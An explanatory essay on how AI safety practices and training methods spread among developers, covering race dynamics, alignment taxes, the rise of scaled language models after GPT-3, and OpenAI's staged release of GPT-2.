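# Persuading one leading AI developer and persuading all of them: how training methods and safety practices spread

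## Why one developer is easier to persuade than all of them

AI safety practices are ways of training, testing or releasing AI systems that make accidents and misuse less likely. They help only if the organisations that build these systems use them. Someone promoting a practice, such as an academic with a new training method or a charity that wants outside testing, can try to persuade one leading company or the whole field. Persuading one company is much easier, and this has as much to do with the number of companies to persuade and the competition between them as with the promoter's skill at persuasion.

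A developer is any organisation that trains general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A leading developer, or frontier lab, is one of the few whose models are the best available or close to it.

Developers build a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict parts of a huge body of data, typically the next word of a text. In post-training, the developer turns the result into something people can use, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. The general recipe for the whole process (the network's architecture, the data and the objective) is called the training paradigm. A safety proposal that adds a step to post-training leaves the rest of the process alone, whereas one that changes the paradigm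 requires a company to give up the recipe it has bought hardware and hired staff to carry out.

A developer adopts a practice when it puts the practice to use. Endorsing a practice is easier because it takes only a statement of support. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival companies, soon voiced support, as the economists Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Their statements were endorsements, and a company adopts such a slowdown only when it runs its own research more slowly than it could. A practice spreads when other developers adopt it after the first, whether they copy it, discover it independently, agree on it with rivals or obey a law.

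### Why one company is within reach

Someone who needs to persuade only one company can choose which one to approach. Developers differ in how seriously their leaders take the risks of AI, and the persuader can start with the most receptive developer and try another if it refuses.

One developer is also easier to persuade because few people make its decisions. *Reshaping the AI Industry* (Ruthenis, 2022), an essay for people who want the field to take safety seriously, divides direct appeals to the industry into two kinds. "Macro" appeals try to change what the whole field regards as respectable, while "micro" efforts target particular leaders, down to working out which argument would move one specific person. Ruthenis favors the micro approach because a small minority of researchers produces half of all progress in AI, and because the persuader can see whether the company agreed and change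 the argument if it did not.

Staff can also help persuade their own company. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies consist of people who care how their products affect others, and that employees of technology companies have already shown this. An employee who favours a practice knows the decision-maker's objection and can often build a prototype that settles what the practice would require. A dozen such employees are a visible group inside one company but would hardly be noticed if they were spread across the whole field.

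Finally, one company can adopt a practice without outside enforcement. Once the leadership has decided, managers can write the practice into the training code and check that engineers follow it. But a company can still fail to follow a practice it has adopted. Ruthenis imagines industry leaders who promise to use a safety method as soon as their models become dangerous, and who then misjudge when that happens. If the method needs fresh tuning for each new architecture, researchers must also do that work on every run, including the ones nobody is watching. Managers have the authority to correct these failures within their company, while no one has comparable authority over the whole field.

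Ruthenis, who advocates the micro approach, concedes that another change of paradigm could displace the researchers it persuades. Most of the leading researchers of symbolic AI, the older tradition that relied on hand-written rules, lost their positions when machine learning took over. Ruthenis expects such a change to do little harm, because the views of leading researchers should spread to everyone else first. This is a guess, and the essay offers no cases to support it.

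### Why the whole field is not

An appeal to every developer has to persuade the least receptive one. Ruthenis assumes that most researchers and managers have already heard the argument about AI risk and rejected it. Drawing on research into public opinion, Ruthenis argues that repeating it rarely helps, because people who know a subject well resist attempts to change their beliefs about it, and a failed attempt makes the next one harder. In a comment on the essay, Koen Holtman replied that the persuader can ask for less. Managers who dismiss forecasts of catastrophe may well agree that long-term risks deserve more work. This seems right within limits, since a company can adopt a practice without sharing the fears of the person who proposed it.

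It does not help with the AI developers who read no safety papers and belong to no industry group. In a comment on the same essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth made the related argument that computation keeps getting cheaper and published algorithms keep accumulating, so somebody outside the industry would eventually build an unsafe system even if the entire industry were persuaded. He thought agreement across the industry would delay this.

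New developers also keep arriving, and somebody has to persuade each of them. Their arrival may change the incentives of existing developers too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which fragmentation of the industry shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. The result is theoretical and assumes that the pool stays fixed, but it suggests that each new developer can make the existing ones harder to persuade.

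Competition remains an obstacle even when everyone believes the argument. Careful development takes time and money that a company could have spent on getting ahead. Askell and colleagues describe how a company that cuts its safety spending to move faster improves its expected place in the race and worsens the others' places, which gives them a reason to cut as well. All of them would prefer that everybody take care, but each does better by cutting, given what it expects the rest to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

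*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) discusses a proposed code of evidence for safety claims, under which laboratories would disclose more and let outsiders try to refute their results. A laboratory that adopts the code alone has what Navaie calls a first-mover disadvantage, because it bears the burden of complying while its rivals put the same effort into speed, which brings them funding, staff and market position.

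The phrase is easily confused with first-mover advantage, the reward for bringing a product to market before anyone else. The two are linked because a developer that goes first on safety loses more when being first to market is more profitable. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this reward may be small or absent in AI, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research without paying for it. They also ask why drug companies, which gain from speed too, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the firms that sell them.

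Askell and colleagues argue that competitors are more likely to cooperate anyway if they trust one another, gain a lot when everyone cooperates, lose little when they cooperate and a rival doesn't, gain little by not cooperating when a rival does, and lose heavily when nobody cooperates. Navaie would rather change the payoffs through institutions. Conferences could require the evidence for acceptance, funders could set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets for attempts at refutation, and regulators could write the requirements into procurement rules. He concedes that these measures would not remove the disadvantage for a laboratory that competes purely on capability. Someone trying to persuade a single receptive company needs neither the five conditions nor the institutional changes.

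### Ten developers and a probability of 0.7

Suppose there are ten developers, and that each would accept a given proposal with probability 0.7, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one accepts is

$$1 - 0.3^{10} \approx 0.999994.$$

The chance that a particular developer accepts, say the current leader, is 0.7. The chance that all ten accept is

$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.028.$$

So a proposal that appeals equally to each company will almost certainly be accepted by at least one developer but not by all of them. The chance that at least one of three leading developers accepts is about 0.97. If the field grows to twenty developers, the chance that all of them accept drops below one in a thousand. For an even chance of persuading all ten, each would need to accept with probability 0.93.

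These figures assume that developers decide independently, which describes the industry poorly. Developers read the same papers and hire from the same pool of people, so evidence that convinces one is likely to convince others. Suppose instead that the evidence for the practice is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that each developer accepts the practice with probability 0.95 if the evidence is strong and 0.45 if it is weak. Each still accepts with probability 0.7 overall.

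| What the persuader needs | Independent decisions | Shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten | 0.999994 | 0.999 |
| One named leader | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| All ten | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Persuading all ten companies has become about ten times as likely, though no single company is any easier to persuade. Dependence between their decisions changes the size of the gaps between the rows but not their order. Persuading all ten can never be more likely than persuading the named leader, because the leader is one of the ten. For the same reason, persuading at least one can never be less likely than persuading the leader. Someone who wants to persuade the whole field may therefore do better to produce one very clear experiment than to improve ten separate pitches.

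Developers also watch one another, so one company's acceptance can make the next company more or less likely to accept. Suppose the first of ten companies accepts with probability 0.7, and each acceptance raises the next company's probability to 0.9. The probability that all ten accept is then 0.27. If each acceptance instead lowers the next company's probability to 0.6, because holding out has become more profitable, the probability that all ten accept is 0.007.

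Fudenberg and Koh offer a model of when it goes which way. Two firms each choose, at every moment, how fast to advance their capabilities, from zero to a maximum speed of one. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of institutions, rises at a constant speed $g$ below one. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate $\beta$. For two firms that start level at the threshold, racing forever is worth no more than keeping pace with safety when

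$$\lambda^{\text{eff}} \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta),$$

where $\lambda^{\text{eff}}$ is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth what it is actually worth. The right-hand side is the extra growth in profit that each firm gets when both race instead of pacing themselves. But a firm that pulls ahead alone collects $\alpha$ without suffering $\beta$, so restraint can break down even where both firms would be better off with it.

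In the model, racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low, and pacing replaces it when the danger is high. In between, both are equilibria, and the same two firms may race or hold back depending on what each expects of the other. In that middle range, a persuader who changes one firm's conduct and makes the change visible might change the other's as well. Visibility matters because pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. However, the model has only two firms and assumes that they care only about profit.

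There is a little experimental evidence on people in a comparable position. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved them forward one step. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it built up a private risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The data supported neither of the two preregistered predictions: that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices.

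In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round predicted an unsafe choice. The finding about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. Its main coefficient is narrowly significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The participants were also playing a short game for small sums, and a board of directors may not choose as they did. Within those limits, the first result suggests that abstention can spread as easily as adoption.

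### The safety tax

How much a company risks by going first depends on the cost of the practice, usually called the safety tax or alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a discussion site where many safety researchers write, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned (that it pursues what people intend), relative to the cost of an unaligned alternative. This can include money, developers' time, extra computation and lost performance. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to release the unaligned version, while at the maximum tax, alignment destroys all performance and the choice is between an unaligned system and none. For cases between these extremes, Paul Christiano, whom the entry cites, distinguishes between finding actors who are willing to pay the tax and doing research to reduce it.

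Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, distinguishes three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment work, such as researchers' hours and human raters' pay. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes after pretraining to align the model enough to release it.

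Leike gives rough numbers for the last two. He guesses that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model underneath it. The alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months, but a later model needed only about three because the team could reuse data and code. Most of the development cost also did not depend on the size of the model. A company therefore spends less time and money on alignment work after the first model, and the development cost shrinks relative to the cost of the underlying model as models grow. Leike warns, however, that more capable models will at some point need new techniques, and the savings from the old ones will not carry over.

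Leike proposes measuring the performance tax in inference compute, the computation used to run a model after training. Suppose the unaligned model reaches performance $Z$ on a task and the aligned model reaches only $Z'$. If the aligned model needs $T\%$ more inference compute to reach $Z$, the tax is $T\%$. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one uses twice the compute, so its tax is 100%. Leike's other example is a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks. He puts its tax at 40%, but if only the extra answers count, as in the first example, it should be 30%.

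The measure expresses a loss of quality as a price, which customers can compare. Business customers who use a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers, so Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. His example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released with conservative safeguards. These interfered with some legitimate uses, and two competitors with fewer safeguards, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, saw wider adoption. Leike acknowledges that the products also differed in other ways, so the example is weak evidence.

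Developers may be able to bear a far larger tax where there is no market. Leike considers a developer that uses its own AI systems for alignment research. If the computation for that research is 1% of the cost of developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% raises it to 11%. Some taxes are negative, because the aligned model does better on standard tests than the original. This is the basis for the claim that certain safety methods bring developers enough benefit to offset their cost.

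### Practices that need one adopter and practices that need everyone

Some practices protect whoever adopts them. If a developer trains its model to stop inventing medical facts, that developer's users are safer whatever the competition does. Others work the way a published discovery does. One developer that finds a cheap way to detect deception in a model, and says how, has done the job for all. Economists who study shared goods call this a best-shot problem, because the total benefit depends on the largest single contribution:

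$$\text{protection} = \max(x_1, \dots, x_n),$$

where $x_i$ is what developer $i$ contributes. In a weakest-link problem the smallest contribution decides:

$$\text{protection} = \min(x_1, \dots, x_n).$$

Safeguards against misuse tend to be weakest-link practices. If nine developers train their models to refuse to help with a biological weapon and a tenth, with an equally capable model, does not, an attacker will use the tenth. The probability of success is therefore the one at the top of the table for a best-shot practice and the one at the bottom for a weakest-link practice. The formula is a simplification, because while only the leader's model has the dangerous ability, only the leader's safeguard matters.

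Google DeepMind (2025) called the security of advanced models "a collective-action problem" because one company's measures lose much of their social value if others do not take them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says more generally that certain mitigations protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. It also lets the company consider rivals' safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, on the reasoning that if comparable models with few safeguards are already public, one more adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but it means that one developer who does not adopt safeguards can weaken those of developers who had.

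Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its own safety policy. In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research institute GovAI reports that the February 2026 version separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and that some of the recommendations were unilateral commitments in the earlier policy.

### Would developers use a method that worked?

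People who work on AI safety disagree about how much of this matters. Many expect the leading developers to adopt an effective alignment method almost as soon as it exists, because the companies' leaders have their own doubts about safety, customers prefer systems that do what they ask, and no shareholder profits from a catastrophe. On this view, the hard part is inventing the method, and developers will need little persuading to use it.

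Ruthenis doubts that the whole AI community would adopt a trick that robustly solved the alignment problem if it raised the compute needed to train any model by 10%, or was a bit awkward to implement. Ruthenis asks why researchers would go to that trouble then if they won't go to some trouble for safety today. A concrete solution would be more persuasive than a warning, but it may well be a collection of untidy heuristics that improve the odds of success without guaranteeing it, and developers could easily put off adopting those.

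By the arithmetic above, both expectations could be right about the same method, because the optimists mostly have the few leading developers in mind, while Ruthenis is asking about everyone who trains a model. The kind of tax also matters. Using 10% more training compute is a development tax, which a company pays once per model and can spread over all its sales. That makes it easier to bear than the 10% performance tax that worried Leike, which affects every answer the model gives.

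John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested a more mundane explanation for slow adoption in another comment on the essay. He thought machine-learning researchers underrated practical alignment techniques even when judged only on near-term usefulness. His reasons included poor marketing, a lack of benchmarks and datasets, and the need to run experiments with human subjects. If he was right, someone promoting a technique may sometimes achieve more by publishing a good dataset than by arguing about risk.

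## How large self-supervised language models became the common method

In 2017 researchers usually trained a new model for each language task, such as translating, answering questions, or sorting film reviews into positive and negative. By 2023 nearly every developer of general-purpose AI began by training the same kind of model in the same way, on as much text as it could collect. No one had campaigned for this change. Several of the companies that switched already had the money, hardware and staff to do so earlier, so their delay gives some idea of what they still needed to be convinced of.

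### Predicting the next word

Researchers call pretraining on next-word prediction self-supervised because the text itself contains the right answers. Earlier methods mostly relied on people to label examples, which is slow and expensive, whereas a developer can pretrain on any text it can get. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI chose pages linked on the forum site Reddit, if the link had earned at least three points from other users.

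A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training loss measures how badly it did:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the token that actually came next, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1, and 1.39 if it gave each one a probability of 0.25. Training changes the parameters slightly to lower the loss, then repeats this on more text.

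Researchers often report the perplexity, $e^L$, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. A loss of 1.39 corresponds to a perplexity of 4. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, GPT-2 lowered the record perplexity from 99 to 8.6.

OpenAI argued that predicting words could produce a useful system because varied text contains natural examples of many tasks. For example, a web page might give a French sentence and then its English translation, and a model that predicts the English well has learned something about translating. GPT-2 could translate, summarise and answer questions to some degree without training aimed at those tasks, although it was far behind specialised systems.

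The network is nearly always a transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017. It represents each token as a list of numbers, a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of identical blocks. In each block, a step known as self-attention computes for position $i$ a weighted average over the positions up to and including it:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is a vector computed from the token at position $j$ and the weights $a_{ij}$ add up to one. A pronoun can thus take most of its weight from the noun it refers to, even if the noun is several sentences back. A small network then processes each position separately, and the next block repeats both steps.

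Recurrent networks, which had dominated the field until then, process the words of a text in sequence. A transformer processes all positions of a training text at once. This suits graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel, and it made much larger models affordable.

### What the scaling laws promised

Training a transformer takes about

$$C \approx 6ND$$

arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Its training covered 300 billion tokens, according to the researcher Andrej Karpathy in a post that Willison (2024) quotes. So

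$$C \approx 6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3 \times 10^{23}.$$

A processor doing a hundred trillion operations a second would need a century for that.

The argument for spending so much came four months before GPT-3, in a paper on scaling laws by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. They trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss fell smoothly as the models grew. With enough data, it was proportional to $N^{-0.076}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so a model with ten times as many parameters had a loss about 16% lower. This improvement was small but regular over several orders of magnitude, so a company could train a few small models, extend the curve and estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it. But nobody could have used the curve to predict specific abilities, such as GPT-3's ability to write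 working code.

Kaplan's team recommended spending most of any extra computation on making the model bigger. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, found that this left large models short of data. They fitted the formula

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}},$$

in which 1.69 is the loss that no amount of scale removes, and the two fractions are the penalties for a small model and for a small dataset. Gopher, DeepMind's largest language model at the time, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The formula puts its penalty for size at 0.05 and its penalty for data at 0.25. Hoffmann's team then trained Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, for about the same computation. Its penalties were 0.08 and 0.16, so the total loss fell from 1.99 to 1.94, and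 it did better than Gopher on most tests. Researchers at Epoch AI later found errors in the published constants but confirmed the practical rule, which is to use about twenty tokens per parameter.

| Model | Developer and date of publication | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Operations ($6ND$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
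| Gopher | DeepMind, December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind, March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | Google, April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| LLaMA (largest) | Meta, February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 | 5.5 × 10²³ |

Google trained PaLM before the Chinchilla result was public. Meta knew the result when it built LLaMA, and trained the smaller versions on well over twenty tokens per parameter to get good models that were cheap to run. By Meta's account, the version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most tests with about a quarter of the training computation.

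### Companies that already had the means

OpenAI released its first GPT in June 2018. It was a transformer with 117 million parameters that learned to predict the next word in books. Google followed in October with BERT, another self-supervised transformer. BERT learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides of the gap, which made it good at interpreting text but poor at writing it. That suited Google, whose main product was a search engine, and it began using BERT in search the following year. OpenAI stayed with next-word prediction and made its models bigger. GPT-2 had more than ten times as many parameters as GPT, and GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The design hardly changed. Karpathy noted that GPT-3 could take in twice as much text at once as GPT-2, but he could think of few other differences.

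Other developers were close behind OpenAI in scale. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019. Google released T5, with 11 billion parameters, that October. Meena, a Google chatbot from January 2020, took roughly 1.1 × 10²³ operations to train, about a third as many as GPT-3.

The most careful attempt to explain why OpenAI was first is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that Ben Cottier carried out in 2022. Cottier studied how GPT-3 and similar models spread. He uses "diffusion" to mean that somebody acquires a product of AI research, such as a trained model, a dataset, code or an insight. He built a database of training costs, team sizes and publication decisions, and interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts, of whom about 17 had worked on large language models.

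Cottier defines a GPT-3-like model as one that predicts text token by token, uses all its parameters on every token, and took at least 10²³ operations to train. The computation threshold is an imperfect stand-in for ability, because a developer can waste computation. Seven of his nine cases qualify, including GPT-3. PanGu-α, from Huawei and its partners, and GPT-NeoX-20B, from the volunteer research group EleutherAI, fell short.

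Cottier counts 7 months from GPT-3's publication until DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher. But DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 and kept it private for a year, so the gap between the two publications was 19 months. Cottier also guesses that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 seven months before publishing it, which would mean DeepMind finished its model about 14 months after OpenAI did.

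The other figure is 23 months, the time until a deliberate attempt to replicate GPT-3 succeeded and the result was available to outsiders. Meta published that model, OPT-175B, in May 2022. It was only partly open, since researchers had to apply for the parameters, and Cottier thought that hundreds to thousands of them could get approval. OPT-175B was also about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on the 14 tests for which he had results from both, which only just met his standard for an equally good model.

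Meta needed far less than 23 months to do the work. Cottier estimates that the project took 78 days, including 33 days of training, and the paper followed about four months later. Meta therefore seems to have started about 16 months after GPT-3 came out. Meta said it took on the project because other companies' restrictions on access were holding back research into the flaws of large models. Nobody could have made that complaint until several such models existed and access to them was restricted.

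Waiting also made the job cheaper. Cottier's estimates, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets, are these:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for the final training run | $12M ($5M–33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–2.3M) |
| All computation, including trial and error | $49M ($15M–130M) | $6M ($4M–10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta's processors were up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used, and code for training at this scale was public by 2022. Following the Chinchilla recipe would have cut the cost of training a GPT-3 equivalent by another factor of three.

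### What slowed the spread and what sped it up

Cottier ranks access to computation as the main obstacle. He estimates that computation for a typical project costs 16 times as much as the team's salaries, with an interval from 3 to 81. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 would have cost about $660,000, a small fraction of the computing bill. EleutherAI set out to replicate GPT-3 but produced a model with only 20 billion parameters, largely because it could not get enough processors.

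Cottier puts expertise in machine learning and engineering next. It matters more than the salary figures suggest, because few people have debugged a training run spread over hundreds of processors, and money can only partly replace them. He estimates that with about $2 million for computation, only the best three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3. With $10 million, a team could afford failed runs and would need only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them.

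These obstacles kept the number of developers small. Cottier was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3, every publicly known model like it came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million, or from a partnership with one. Persuading all the makers of such models in 2022 would have meant persuading about a dozen organisations. Far more people could run a model once they had its parameters. Cottier estimated that the computing for even the largest practical deployment cost about a fifth as much as development.

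He ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up the spread, followed by sponsored computation and open-source tools for large training runs. CoreWeave, a young cloud-computing company, gave EleutherAI free use of its processors because it wanted someone to test them on large models. French research agencies paid about €3 million for the training of BLOOM, an open model that hundreds of volunteers built.

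Sponsorship mattered for newcomers but hardly at all for Google and DeepMind, which already had the resources they needed. Cottier thinks they lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 would be so useful and that the gains from scale would be so predictable. After seeing GPT-3, they built Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM.

Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up the companies' work on large language models by six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. He first estimated how far ahead of schedule GPT-3 was. Based on the average trend in training computation, a model of that size would have been expected in June 2022. Record-setting models run ahead of the average, and adjusting for this moved the expected date to July 2020, only two months after GPT-3 appeared. One researcher's remark suggested that GPT-3 was about a year early. Cottier's weighted average was 11 months, which he then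 shortened because of what people at the companies had told him.

Researchers who had worked at DeepMind and Google disagreed about GPT-3's importance. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, said his new colleagues started to scale up language models soon after he arrived, partly because they wanted to use them in alignment research. GPT-3, he said, "did add an organizational push." Iulia Turc, who had worked on language models at Google, found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. She thought Google had the resources to build such a model first, but did not know whether it would have made this a priority.

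The claim that the two laboratories lacked conviction is an inference from a few conversations and from how quickly they moved afterwards. Cottier knew almost nothing about their plans in 2020 and could not tell whether rumours, the paper or the later publicity had prompted them to act. The claim that they had the means is much firmer, because a company that had trained Meena in January 2020 could have trained a GPT-3 that year if it had wanted one.

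### Diffusion cascades

A model can spread even if its developer never releases it. When things that help to build a model spread, such as tools, datasets, smaller models and published details, the model itself spreads faster. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade. Each release may look harmless alone, but together they fill the gaps in what outsiders know.

Megatron-LM is his best example. OpenAI did not publish the software it used to train GPT-3, but NVIDIA had already released Megatron-LM in 2019 as the code for its own enlarged version of GPT-2. In 2021, NVIDIA researchers and their collaborators published a guide to running it on thousands of processors. NVIDIA had a commercial reason to publish both, since the code makes it easier to train language models on NVIDIA's hardware. Meta used Megatron-LM for OPT-175B, the Israeli company AI21 Labs for Jurassic-1-Jumbo, EleutherAI for GPT-NeoX-20B,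 and the volunteers for BLOOM.

Published details also help replicators. Every developer in Cottier's sample disclosed its model's architecture and at least some of its training settings, such as how fast to adjust the parameters. EleutherAI took its settings from the GPT-3 paper because it could not afford to search for its own. Cottier estimates that full disclosure of the settings saves a replicator about 8% of the computing cost (interval 1% to 20%). EleutherAI also published a large text collection, the Pile, and Meta trained OPT-175B partly on it.

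On his scale of importance from 1 to 5, open-source tools score 5, accumulated details from research papers 4, and open datasets and smaller models 3 each. The scores are personal judgments, but the order makes sense for the years he studied, when text was easy to find and code that could use a thousand processors efficiently was rare.

A cascade mostly helps developers who are behind. Cottier was 90% confident that code released a year or more after the original model would speed up the leading developers' next models by no more than a month, because they had private versions of the same tools. The leading developers instead learned from one another that a method worked. Jack Clark made the same point in *Import AI 377*, his newsletter on AI research, about a voice-cloning system that Microsoft described but did not release. He wrote that showing that something is possible sometimes does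 more to start its spread than distributing the original research.

### GPT-2 and the attempt to set an example

Clark was at OpenAI in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2. OpenAI published a paper and the smallest version of the model, but withheld the training code, the dataset and the larger versions, including the full model with 1.5 billion parameters. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others online.

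OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway. It said it aimed to limit how many organisations could do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss when researchers should withhold their work. Researchers in biotechnology and computer security had argued for years about publishing dangerous findings, and OpenAI hoped that its experiment would give AI researchers a case to discuss. It was trying to persuade the whole field to adopt a practice by adopting it first.

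The early response to GPT-2 was poor. Academic language researchers were largely negative, Howard (2019) reported that week in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted media attention. The wider AI research community was split between those who saw a smart precaution and those who saw a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

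In May OpenAI moved from refusal to a staged release. It published a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions with selected partners who studied misuse and detection. At each stage OpenAI considered, among other things, how soon others could build the same thing. It released the 355-million version partly because it thought many groups could already train an equivalent.

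Some developers did follow the example. In its review that August, OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible." Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, had decided not to release a large GPT-2-based model of its own. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of Grover, a model for writing and detecting fake news. AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator that was no larger than models already public. More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, but none had yet released a full-size model.

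According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Connor Leahy announced that he had reproduced GPT-2 and would release it in deliberate defiance of OpenAI. After discussing the plan with people who disagreed, he publicly changed his mind. This is as clear a case of persuasion as any in the episode, but he gave up less than it first seemed. In *Addendum*, a follow-up post, Leahy reported that his model had a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, where GPT-2 had 8.6, and he doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI and followed the paper as closely as he could, so the details that OpenAI left out made a difference.

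They did not stop two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, who with colleagues released a replica of the full model in August, described in *OpenGPT-2*. Its perplexity was similar to the original's on most datasets. Neither student had worked on language models before. Google provided the computation, which they valued at about $50,000, through a scheme that gives researchers free use of its processors. They adapted Grover's code, so a team that had withheld its own large model unwittingly helped others release one like OpenAI's.

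Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to reproduce, and that they had shown it wasn't. They thought it was reasonable to release their own model because many others could do the same, and because large models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. Google uses similar reasoning today when it considers how much risk a release adds to what rivals have already made public. The students also tried several times, without success, to reach the GPT-2 team about technical details, while OpenAI complained that it was hard to know whom to contact at other organisations about unreleased work.

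Google itself published T5 that October, with seven times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, and made the trained model free to download. In November, after withholding it for nine months, OpenAI released the full GPT-2. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it accepted that determined people could replicate such models even if nobody released them. Withholding a model is a weakest-link practice, which fails if any one capable group doesn't follow it, and a single student project had already ended its effect.

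To imitate OpenAI's training text, the students had collected their own and put it online as OpenWebText. The dataset remained in use after the dispute and met new demand when chatbots became popular, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023). In an essay that Willison (2024) excerpts, Clark later compared the GPT-2 decision to that of an investor who is right about what will happen but wrong about when.

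### Persuasion or demonstrated payoff

In 2019, OpenAI argued at length for releasing models in stages, and a handful of groups imitated its staged release for a few months. Rivals adopted the training method it used that year as soon as they believed it worked, although OpenAI never asked anyone to.

Before GPT-3's results could persuade other developers, someone had to be persuaded to approve the model without them. OpenAI committed about $12 million to the final training run on the strength of GPT-2 and a set of scaling curves. Cottier thinks this willingness to pay was probably the main reason OpenAI built such a model before Google did. The persuasion took place inside one company, where a few people could make the decision and bear the loss if they were wrong.

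After that, it was mainly the result that persuaded people. OpenAI wrote the GPT-3 paper to avoid excitement and published it without the usual blog post for a big result. For six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak. They rose sharply in July 2020, when people with early access began to post examples online. The most popular examples showed GPT-3 writing working software from a plain description. The search data is good evidence about public attention but weaker evidence about decisions at DeepMind or Google, whose researchers could read the paper for themselves.

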